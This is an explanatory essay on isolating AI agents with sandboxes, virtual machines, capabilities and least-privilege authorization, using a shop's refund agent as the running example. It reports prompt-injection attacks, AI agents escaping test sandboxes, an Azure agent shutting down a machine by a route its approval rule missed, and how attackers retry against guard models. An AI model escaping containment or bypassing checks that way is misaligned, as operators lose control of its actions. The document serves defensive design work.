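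gVisor's running cost comes mostly from system calls. In a test that gVisor (2021) published, a very simple system call took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux and 830 when gVisor intercepted it using the processor's virtualization features. Another method of interception took 6,249 nanoseconds, but gVisor has since replaced it with a faster default. Reading and writing memory that a program already holds costs nothing extra, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. A script that adds up a long column of numbers will therefore hardly slow down, while one that opens thousands of small files may slow down a lot. Files in a folder shared with the host are especially slow because, as Google Cloud explains, gVisor has to check on every access whether something outside has changed them.

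Compatibility is a smaller objection to gVisor than it used to be. For a demonstration in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (April 2026), gVisor developers Perot and Chen ran three different agents, a Chrome browser and Docker inside gVisor sandboxes. They had to replace some hostnames with fixed network addresses because one tool's name lookup didn't work. Both developers know gVisor unusually well, so others may have more trouble.

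### A process sandbox for each command

Wang and Zheng published Sandlock in May 2026. They designed it for agents that write software on a developer's own computer. Such an agent may run a Python command that takes only 50 milliseconds, so it makes little sense to wait several times as long for a container to start. Sandlock confines each command separately and doesn't need administrator rights.

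Sandlock's main design decision is where to make each check. Some rules are known before the command starts, such as which folders it may read. Sandlock passes these to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them without further help. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which internet address it contacts. For these, the kernel pauses the command and notifies a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox.

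Sandlock's supervisor copies the address from the command's memory once, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using that copy. If it instead approved the address and told the kernel to continue, the kernel would read the address from memory again, and another part of the command could have replaced it with a forbidden one by then. The supervisor leaves restrictions on file paths to Landlock, which doesn't have this weakness. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can make a decision safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

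The supervisor can also store the command's file changes separately so that a person can review them and decide whether to keep them. It can't do this for network traffic, so the shop can discard a script's damage to order files but can't recall an email the script has sent.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to start-up. Redis, a database program, ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within normal variation between runs, but reached about 76 per cent of its usual throughput under Docker. Connections that the supervisor has to handle are slower, with a round trip of 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this is still far shorter than a call to a language model.

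Wang and Zheng also checked ten operations that Sandlock should allow or refuse, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder, and it handled all ten correctly. These checks test whether the rules work on straightforward requests, not whether a determined attacker can break them. Sandlock's threat assumptions leave out the most serious attacks. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent, and they exclude kernel bugs and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing). They recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

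### A virtual machine on a laptop, and who uses one

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) assumes that the agent is the attacker and already has full control of everything inside its sandbox, whether because of a prompt injection or the model's own mistake. It runs coding agents on a Mac in a small virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. It shares the user's current folder with the machine and keeps the agent's login details outside, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. The only exception is a first login inside the sandbox, after which SideKernel moves the details out.

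Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. When a program in the virtual machine starts accepting network connections, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so the case for its security is based on its architecture.

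SideKernel's evaluation tested features, not speed. Prasakis ran 23 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a user can paste an image into the agent's session. SideKernel and a rival, Docker Sandboxes, each passed 19, and three other products passed 12. Because Prasakis built one of the products and chose the tests, the results are more useful as a list of features than as a ranking.

Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38 per cent) ran their agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Of those 35, 21 had never considered sandboxing and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

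The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects sandbox use to be less common among ordinary users. However, the survey may have undercounted sandbox use among its respondents. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox explained that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some of them may have been using one.

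Of the 33 current and former users, 4 found their sandbox slow, while 8 disliked having to set everything up again and 8 had trouble with networking. Copying over the user's tools and settings may therefore do more for adoption than making a sandbox start faster. A modest boundary switched on by default could also prevent more harm than a stronger one that most people never install. The refund agent avoids this problem because the shop can set up the server once, instead of relying on someone to choose a sandbox every day.

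### When the host is untrusted

The boundaries so far protect the host from the agent, but a trusted execution environment also protects the software inside it from the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system can't read it or alter it undetected. The processor also signs a record of the software the virtual machine started with, which an outsider can check.

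KNOX, which Duddu and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses this hardware to let a regulator check how a company's agent behaves without seeing the model's weights or trusting the company's own report. The agent's control program runs in an encrypted virtual machine on an Intel processor, and its models run on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with similar protection. One model plans the tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A monitor then blocks calls that depart from the plan, while seccomp, Landlock and resource limits confine the tools.

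Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 100 cases of forbidden operations. The monitor alone prevented 74 per cent. It stopped every violation that passed through it, but only 48 per cent of those a tool committed from inside its own code. Adding the operating-system sandbox prevented all 100. So even with expensive hardware isolating the whole machine, the agent's tools needed an ordinary process sandbox.

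The monitoring and signed records added less than 1 per cent to the running time. That excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware, which was below 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks. KNOX doesn't prevent leaks through timing and other side channels, and Duddu and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the machine from their threat model. The hardware's signed record also doesn't directly prove that KNOX installed the right seccomp and Landlock rules for a particular task.

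This kind of hardware is useful when someone has to run an agent on a computer they don't trust, or prove to an outsider what ran there. The shop controls its own server and has no outsider to convince. Encrypting the agent's memory would not stop the agent from paying the wrong refund.

### Three products with different boundaries

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company chose isolation boundaries for three products built on Claude. The choices depended mostly on where the agent runs and what its users can be expected to understand.

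In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude can write and run code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with files that last only for the session. Because nothing runs on the user's computer, the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no access to the user's own files and no permanent workspace.

Claude Code is a programming agent that runs on the user's computer, where it needs the user's files and tools. At first, Anthropic let it read freely but required approval for every write, shell command and network connection, which seemed workable because most users are developers who can judge a command. But users soon approved prompts with less care, so Anthropic added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and write in the project folder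 without asking, and has no network access by default. With the sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

That figure measures how much less often the agent interrupts people. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions people would have caught through the removed prompts, or how many the sandbox now blocks. The change still makes sense if people were approving most prompts without much thought.

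Because a program outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to confine each command, a prompt injection or a careless approval can cause a command to run unconfined. The boundary must also be in place before any untrusted input arrives. Researchers reported flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user agreed to trust the project, and Anthropic changed it to wait for that agreement.

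Claude Cowork does general office work, and its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore gave them a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer, where it can reach the agent's own settings folder and a folder the user has chosen, while the user's login details stay outside the virtual machine. The chosen folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

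At first, the program that directs the agent also ran in the virtual machine, so Cowork couldn't report the problem if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program out of the virtual machine and left only the code it executes inside. The company considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach. But the directing program handles untrusted text, and a bug in it would now let an attacker reach the user's computer without escaping the virtual machine.

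The virtual machine also keeps out a company's security software, which normally checks employees' computers for suspicious activity. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Whether stronger isolation is the right investment

Some people doubt that even virtual machines will contain the most capable agents. *Airlock* (2026), a study of sandboxes for rogue agents, cites an August 2026 article by the security firm Trail of Bits titled *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. Prasakis refers to an incident the month before, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has also seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

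Incidents like these are a reason to strengthen boundaries, but they don't show how much harm a stronger boundary would prevent. An agent can often do harm without escaping. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) considers an agent that manages a company's servers and is allowed to change how many copies of a service are running. The agent could shut the service down by setting that number to zero. Running the agent inside a virtual machine would not reduce the damage, because this is an ordinary use of a permitted tool.

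gVisor's own documentation makes a similar concession. An attacker who takes over a program in a gVisor sandbox keeps all the access that the sandbox allows, and the developers say that a sandbox is no substitute for a secure architecture. Anthropic describes a case in which Cowork's sandbox worked as designed while data left through an approved destination. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker and gives each job its own virtual machine, but still decides and records each outgoing action separately.

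The case for isolation is that limits on permitted operations are useless if the agent can get around them. In the KNOX test, checking tool calls alone missed about half of the violations that came from inside a tool, which gives this argument some support. Podala Narasimha recommends gVisor or Kata for any agent that runs code it has generated, as one of seven layers of protection. But that proposal contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm each layer would prevent.

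A standard isolation boundary takes little work to adopt. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, once the servers support gVisor or Kata, an operator can select either for an agent in the settings. Deciding which refunds an agent may pay takes much more work, because someone has to understand the business. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software proved dependable across its products, while a proxy it built itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it supports using an established boundary and spending most of the engineering time on the permitted operations and the custom code around them.

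### A rule for choosing

The shop can decide how strong a boundary it needs by listing everything the agent could reach if the boundary failed, then comparing the worst loss with the harm bound that applies while the boundary holds. If the two are equal, a stronger boundary gains nothing. If the worst loss is larger, the shop should first move valuable things out of reach. If a gap remains, it should choose the strongest boundary whose delays and restrictions the work can tolerate. An agent that runs unreviewed code, or opens complicated files from strangers, should not share the host's kernel.

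Suppose the shop keeps the agent, the order database and the payment key on one server. While the boundary holds, the worst financial loss is £10,000. If it fails, the agent could use the key to empty the £500,000 account and copy every customer record. A better sandbox would make this less likely, but moving the key and the refund counter to another machine would limit the loss to £10,000 even after an escape. This works only if that machine accepts nothing but capped refund requests from the agent's server. The order database should move too, behind a service that releases only the order under discussion.

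An escape would still expose any other emails the agent's server was handling. The agent also opens receipts and photographs from strangers, and the software that reads such files is complicated enough to contain exploitable bugs. Neither a process sandbox nor an ordinary container is enough by itself, because both would leave the host's kernel exposed to an attacker who exploited such a bug. WebAssembly would suit a small refund calculator, but someone would have to recompile the software that reads the receipts to run in it.

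This leaves gVisor or a small virtual machine, started afresh for each email and deleted afterwards. This adds 100 or 200 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time the model takes to write a reply. If the shop's rented server supports virtualization, a small virtual machine with few devices is the better choice because it exposes less of the host. Otherwise, the shop can use gVisor's default mode, which doesn't need virtualization. In either case, the shop should copy the receipt into the sandbox instead of using a shared folder, so that the script reading it has no route to the next customer's files.

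## Designing the trusted kernel and the protection domains

Once the payment key and the refund counter are on their own machine, the £10,000 limit depends on the program there that accepts refund requests. If that program has a bug, a stronger sandbox around the agent won't protect the limit. The shop has to decide which components it must rely on and make them small enough for someone to check.

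One way to decide what belongs to the trusted computing base is to take each component in turn and suppose it does the worst its privileges allow. If a limit would then fail, the component belongs to the base for that limit. A component can belong to the base for some limits and not others. For example, a faulty mailer might send a customer's details to a stranger, but it can't pay a refund, so the shop relies on it to protect personal data but not money.

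The result also depends on how the shop divides the system. If one program reads the email, opens the attachments, looks up the order and holds the payment key, every limit depends on trusting all of its code, including the library that decodes photographs. Dividing the program can take most of that code out of the trusted part.

### How OpenSSH moved code out of the trusted part

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. In early versions, a process with superuser privileges, meaning complete control of the machine, handled each connection from start to finish. It needed those privileges for only a few operations, such as checking passwords and proving the server's identity with a private key. But the same process decoded data from users who had not logged in, so a bug in the decoding could give an attacker control of the machine.

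In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split this process in two. A parent process, the monitor, keeps the superuser privileges, and a child process handles the network traffic. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused user identity and can see only an empty directory, in which it can't create files. It has to ask the monitor for anything that requires privileges.

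The monitor's answers reveal very little. For example, the child never receives the server's private key; it sends the monitor a value to sign and gets back a signature. It sends a password and gets back only whether the login succeeded. If the user needs a terminal after login, the monitor opens one and passes the open file descriptor to the child, much as the shell does for `cat`.

The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, each only once. After the two sides have exchanged encryption keys, the child may ask only whether a user name is valid, and after that it may try to authenticate the user. If the child makes a request that isn't allowed at that stage, the monitor shuts down. A general-purpose sandbox can't apply rules like these because it has no information about whether anyone has logged in. It would have to allow the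 process everything that any logged-in user might need.

Once the user has logged in, the child should have that user's privileges and no others. Unix gives an unprivileged process no portable way to change its identity, so the child hands its working state to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child running as the user. Provos and colleagues found transferring this state the hardest part to build, because it included encryption keys, half-processed data and the memory of a compression library.

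Separating the privileged code required changing about 950 lines of existing code and adding about 3,000. Afterwards, 17,589 lines ran without special privileges and 8,391 ran with them, including code from outside libraries. The monitor accounted for only 900 of the privileged lines, while nearly half came from OpenSSL, a cryptography library. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

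Provos and colleagues estimate from the line counts that two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their review of actual flaws is more convincing. Privilege separation would have contained all five serious flaws they discuss, including three that an attacker could exploit without logging in. One was in the compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Others were found only after the separation was in place.

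A flaw in the privileged third of the code could still give an attacker control of the machine. The child can also attack the monitor by sending it malformed requests, open network connections from the server, or use up its processing time. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system's interface is secure, so their design works best with one of the isolation boundaries described earlier. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

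The shop's payment program can follow the same pattern. It accepts a request to pay a refund and replies that it has paid or refused, but it never releases the key.

### Requests that carry their own authority

A program like the monitor has more authority than the programs that call it, so a caller may be able to make it use that authority on the wrong target. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

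Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sets of rights, one from the user and one from its own permission, with no way to specify which to use when opening a file. Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because the directory contained other sensitive files, the directory's name hadn't been chosen when the programmers wrote the code, and some users could legitimately send output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two sets of rights, but some programs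 soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler, so the compiler doesn't have to check anything. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give the Unix equivalent, with open files as the tokens.

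Suppose the shop's payment program accepts messages such as "refund order 4417". It has authority over every order, so the agent can use it on any order it names, including one that a stranger mentions in an email. The shop can prevent this with a dispatcher, an ordinary program that works out which order an email concerns and gives the agent a token for that order alone. The payment program refuses any request without a token, so an order number alone no longer authorizes a refund.

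The dispatcher could become a confused deputy too. If it issued a token for whatever order number appeared in the email, a customer could get a refund on someone else's order by typing its number. To prevent this, the shop can have the customer log in and select the order, so that the token covers only an order the customer is entitled to discuss.

Hardy's remedy works because the compiler's programmers know which token is for statistics and which is for debugging output. A language model that holds two tokens can still use the wrong one, even though *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different. If the agent had tokens for two customers' orders, a line in one customer's email might lead it to quote the other's address. In a fresh sandbox with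 a single order token, the agent has no other order's token to use by mistake.

### Certifying a component before it runs

If the shop wants to use a receipt reader written by a stranger, it should first find out whether the program could send the receipts anywhere. *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) explains how EROS, a research operating system, checks this without examining the program's code. An EROS program can affect only the things for which it holds capabilities, so the system only has to check the capabilities the program starts with.

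Every EROS program starts through a constructor, trusted system code that builds new copies of that program. The developer obtains an empty constructor from another trusted program, the metaconstructor, loads it with the capabilities that each copy will need, and then seals it so that nobody can add more. Before creating a copy, a user can query the constructor to check whether the copy would have any capability to the outside world besides those the user supplies. If not, the user controls every intended channel from the copy to the outside world.

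In *Re: instance and instantiator*, a message sent two days later, Shapiro gives the test behind that answer. A constructor accepts a capability as safe if it is one of the following:

- one of a few kernel capabilities that EROS defines as safe
- a capability that is both read-only and "weak"
- a capability to another sealed constructor whose own programs pass this test

Any other capability makes the program unconfined.

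The "weak" condition closes a gap in read-only access. If a program has read-only access to a container that holds a capability to write to an outside file, it could take out that capability and write to the file without changing the container. When a program fetches a capability through a weak one, EROS makes the fetched capability weak and read-only too, so the restriction applies through any number of nested containers.

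Because a constructor can accept other sealed constructors, developers can build a large confined system from smaller confined parts. The constructor tests each capability at installation and stores the result, so a user's check only requires reading one stored value.

A fake constructor could give false information about all this. To check whether a constructor is genuine, the user can use the metaconstructor, through a capability the system supplies when it creates the user's account. Shapiro concedes that an attacker could defeat the check by getting the user to rely on both a false metaconstructor and a false constructor, but considers this hard to do.

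The certificate is also weaker evidence of confinement than it might seem. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) reports that researchers had verified the confinement mechanism but not its implementation. They had shown that the test was the right one, but not that EROS carried it out correctly. The test also covers only capabilities, which are the intended channels. Shapiro says that unintended channels make it impossible to confine data completely, in a message quoted in *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* (Brunswick, 2005). Authority is different because a program can't send a capability through a channel such as timing. It could use its capability on an outsider's behalf, but only until someone stops the program.

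The shop can do a similar check without EROS by listing the files, network connections and tokens that each sandbox starts with. A receipt reader that starts with only one attachment and a way to return text to the shop would pass. The refund agent would fail because it has to send the customer's email to the company that supplies the model. Personal data can leave through that connection even if the shop removes the agent's other privileges, so the shop has to rely on the supplier not to misuse the data.

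### The evidence for small kernels

All of these designs need a lower layer that keeps the components apart. An operating system such as Linux runs its file systems, network code and device drivers inside the kernel, where a bug in any of them can break the separation. A microkernel keeps only the basic mechanisms for memory, scheduling and communication in the kernel, and runs the rest as separate programs with fewer privileges. The seL4 microkernel has roughly 10,000 lines of C, while Linux has tens of millions.

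seL4 is small enough that researchers could prove its code correct. They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, and a computer checked their proof that the C code always does it. According to seL4's documentation, further proofs show that the specification prevents a program from reading or writing anything without authority. The correctness proof also rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which has caused many of the flaws in ordinary kernels.

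The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the assembly code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output automatically, at least for moderate levels of optimization. The group still relies on manual review for the start-up code, the assembly code and cache handling.

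Two of the remaining assumptions matter especially to someone building on seL4. The first concerns devices, such as network cards, that can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could use one to overwrite memory the kernel is protecting, so seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* calls for drivers that are either verified or wrapped in a verified component that checks the commands they send to the device. The second concerns the confidentiality proof, which covers the places where the kernel stores information but not timing, so one program may still be able to signal to another by varying how long it takes.

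The proofs also don't apply in full to every processor or configuration, and they don't establish whether the access rules are sensible. If the shop's rules gave its agent access to the payment key, seL4 would allow that access.

The US defence agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The team ran seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and put the camera software in a separate Linux virtual machine. DARPA then gave a red team, a group of professional attackers, full control of that Linux system. They could interfere with the camera software but could not break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight.

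This was a harder test than most products face, since the attackers started inside the system. But they were one team with limited time, so their failure doesn't prove that nobody could succeed. The helicopter also suited this kind of separation unusually well. It can fly safely without its camera, so the designers could cut the camera software off from almost everything else. The refund agent can't be cut off from payments in the same way, because it has to affect them to be useful.

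In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser took the Linux flaws publicly rated critical and asked what each would have done in a system built from separate components on a microkernel. They concluded that a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40 per cent of them. Most of the others would have been less serious, because an attacker would have gained control of one component instead of the whole machine. About 4 per cent would have been as serious as before.

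These figures come from reasoning about a hypothetical system, not from attacking a real one. A full replacement for Linux would have new flaws, including mistakes in how its designers assigned privileges, which can't be counted by studying old Linux flaws. Heiser also leads the seL4 work, so he has an interest in the result. The true benefit may be smaller, but some benefit is plausible and would match what happened in OpenSSH, where code that lost its privileges could do less damage when it failed.

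The shop probably won't rebuild its server on seL4, but it can apply the same reasoning at a larger scale by putting the payment program on a machine that runs very little else. That machine's trusted computing base would still include the Linux kernel, but no customer's attachment would reach the machine.

### A model inside the trusted computing base

A designer could add a second language model as a guard. The agent proposes a refund, the guard reads the correspondence, and the payment program pays if the guard approves. This may well catch some bad refunds, but if the guard's approval were the shop's only limit on losses, the guard would be part of the trusted computing base.

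Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model is badly suited to that position. They compare it with a processor feature that marks areas of memory as data, so that the processor will not run their contents as instructions. Many defences rely on this mark and would offer little protection if the processor sometimes ignored it. A model's output can vary even when the input stays the same. If a guard refuses 99 per cent of bad requests, attackers can concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent.

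They can do so by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that models represent text as continuous numbers, so attackers can use optimization to search for an input that looks harmless but gets past the guard. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Those rates are good for a model, but they would be too high for the program that holds the payment key.

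Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using reliable outside information to correct a model's decisions. They cite SkillFence, a system that uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's mistakes about what the person meant. In the shop, the payment program can use the order record to check that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the customer paid, whatever the guard concludes about the customer's story. Christodorescu and colleagues also think it may be impossible to build a defence that depends on a model and can be proved secure.

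The shop already relies on an employee who can make mistakes when reviewing refunds, but the caps on each payment and each day's total still hold if that employee approves a bad one. A guard model could be useful in the same way, as a filter in front of a limit that doesn't depend on the model.

IsolateGPT (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) handles agents that use apps from several outside developers. In a conventional agent, all the apps share one model and one memory, so a malicious app's text can influence how the agent uses the others. IsolateGPT runs each app in an isolated environment with its own model and memory. The trusted component is a hub that passes requests to the apps, carries any messages between them, and asks the user for permission before apps work together. For three quarters of the queries tested, this design added less than 30 per cent to the running time.

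Taking 30 per cent more time is noticeable in a conversation but matters little for an email reply that a customer expects to wait for. Relying on the user's permission is a weaker part of the design. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. If IsolateGPT's users did the same, apps could still influence one another through messages that users had approved without really considering them.

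### Where the trusted part begins

Moving a component can change what has to be trusted, even if its code stays the same. While the program that directs Claude Cowork ran inside the virtual machine, no program outside could grant it an exception. Moving it out made it part of the trusted computing base, because the virtual machine no longer confines it. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators decide which of these servers to allow.

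The order of start-up steps also matters. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. The code that loaded them was in effect part of the trusted computing base, even though it handled files from strangers that could include commands to run at start-up. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same caution as a request from the internet. The shop must therefore set up the sandbox and its network rules before any part of the customer's email goes in.

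Anthropic's home-made proxy failed while the standard components around it held, which is a warning for anyone who writes the trusted part themselves. Anthropic's explanation is that standard components have withstood far more attacks. Home-made components may also be weaker because they tend to handle decisions specific to a product, which are harder to get right. The shop can buy a virtual machine, but it has to write the program that applies its refund rules. It can only keep that program short and use established components where possible, such as a database transaction to update the refund counter.

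### The refund agent's domains

Each time the shop divides the system further, it adds an interface that someone has to check. A split is worthwhile when it separates code that handles untrusted data from code that holds valuable privileges, or when it separates privileges that nobody needs together. Separating two components that read the same input and hold the same privileges achieves little.

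For the refund agent, this suggests seven domains. The costs in the table assume that the other components work correctly, that the payment program pays only once for each order token, and that a reviewer signs off on the ledger every two days.

| Component | Privileges | May call | Worst cost if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Receive email, issue order tokens, start sandboxes | File reader, agent | Every customer's order record, and £10,000 in refunds |
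| File reader | Read one attachment and return text | Nothing | False or hostile text, which could mislead the agent about one order |
| Agent | Read one email and one order, request a refund, write a reply | Model supplier, order service, payment program, mailer | For one email, £200 and that order's data; if the model is bad everywhere, £10,000, every order it handles and 300 unreviewed replies |
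| Order service | Read the order database | Nothing | Every customer's order record, and £10,000 in refunds on false orders |
| Payment program | Hold the payment key, keep the refund counter | Payment provider, order service, ledger | The whole £500,000 account |
| Ledger | Record refunds and the reviewer's approval | Nothing | Up to £5,000 a day in hidden refunds until someone notices |
| Mailer | Look up one address per reply, send email as the shop | Order service, mail server | Misdirected replies, and false messages in the shop's name |

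The agent's row has two costs because its sandboxes protect against only one kind of failure. A hostile email affects only the sandbox that receives it, because the next customer's email goes to a fresh one. But the same model makes the decisions in every sandbox, so if the supplier releases a faulty version, every copy of the agent will have the fault at once, and only the limits outside the agent will contain the total cost.

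The shop's £10,000 limit on financial loss depends on the payment program, the ledger, the systems they run on and the reviewer. The limit holds even if the agent, the file reader and the mailer all fail. Protecting the order records depends instead on the dispatcher, the order service and, for the orders that pass through it, the mailer. It also depends on the model supplier, which receives the text of every email and order the agent handles.

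The payment program deserves most of the checking. It may need only a few hundred lines of the shop's own code, but the libraries it uses to encrypt connections and decode requests also count as trusted code, just as OpenSSL did in the OpenSSH monitor. The shop can also limit the loss from a mistake there by moving most of the £500,000 to an account that the payment key can't draw on. The bank then enforces a limit that doesn't depend on the shop's code.

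The file reader's output needs care, even though the tool looks harmless in the table. Anthropic warns that when one agent reads untrusted content and reports to another, the second may trust the report more than the original because it came from inside the system. An instruction hidden in a receipt is still the customer's text after the file reader extracts it, so it should not expand the agent's privileges. Some designs, such as CaMeL, divide the agent so that the part that plans its actions never reads untrusted text.

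## Granting only the privileges a task needs

The refund agent may read one order and request one refund, but the order and the amount depend on an email that hasn't arrived yet. Someone has to fill in those details once the task is known, before the agent acts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways access rules can be too generous. An agent may have tools its task never needs. It may call a tool at a step that doesn't require it, or call the right tool with the wrong recipient or amount. The tool may return more data than the agent needs. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent may pass on more authority than that part requires.

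*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call is authorized. With control only over the choice of tools, the shop could give its agent a refund tool but couldn't limit which orders the agent refunds.

The rules can come from the developer in advance, from the user through approvals, from a model that reads the user's request, or from a system that learns from earlier tasks.

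### Rules the developer writes in advance

A developer can test fixed rules and ask a colleague to review them, but the same rules have to cover every task. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that handles email. It needs a tool that sends mail to "email Alice an update", but not to "summarize unread emails". If it had the tool while summarizing, an instruction hidden in one of the emails could get it to send private data to a stranger.

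In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) measured this problem with an agent that managed files and email on a Linux computer. They gave it 20 tasks and averaged the results over five trials. With no rules, the agent completed 14.0 tasks. It completed none under rules that blocked every change, because every task involved writing something. Rules that allowed everything except deletion let it complete 12.2, but didn't stop it from forwarding emails when the task didn't call for it.

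A developer can write rules about kinds of data and tools instead of tasks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for this called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, which means the agents cannot change the rules. The developer labels each agent, tool and database with its security attributes. SEAgent then records how information moves between them, and the rules determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user.

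In their smart-home example, an agent reads messages left by guests and can also open the front door. A rule could prevent guests' messages from influencing whether the agent opens the door, whatever task the owner has set. But if the owner asked the agent to let in whoever left the latest message, the rule would block that too, unless it referred the decision to the owner.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection partly on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark used to test many of these systems. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in four settings: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. The attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds.

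No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On separate tests of usefulness, it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT's success rate fell by as much as 34 per cent. These results are strong, but SEAgent assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that the agent exceeds its task only when hostile text prompts it to. The shop can't make the second assumption about a rented model, which may make mistakes without any hostile text.

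The framework also doesn't determine what a task needs. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires, but they concede that this set often isn't known in advance.

### Asking the user to approve

Users don't always pay close attention to what they approve, though it seems natural to ask them because they know better than the developer what a request meant. Besides the 93 per cent approval rate in Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching for problems instead of judging each step.

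*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026) describes a similar problem from Microsoft's first year running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In production, the agent may read freely, must wait for approval before changing anything, and may not delete. This is safe but slow, because a person must approve each change. Microsoft is building a separate guard to allow low-risk actions based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

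An approval rule also has to cover every route to an action. In one run, Azure SRE Agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway, by a route the approval rule didn't cover.

Approval can give an agent new privileges as well as confirm its use of existing ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, when Azure SRE Agent's own account lacks permission for an operation, the agent asks to use a person's permissions for it. Only administrators can approve this, and the system doesn't keep their credentials afterwards. This prevents a junior employee from granting too much, but administrators tend to have the broadest permissions, so a careless approval by one of them could do the most damage.

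### Rules written from the request alone

A language model can write separate rules for every task, but if it reads a prompt injection while doing so, it might grant the permissions an attacker wants. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the rules. That model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name, known email addresses and file names. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's commands against the rules.

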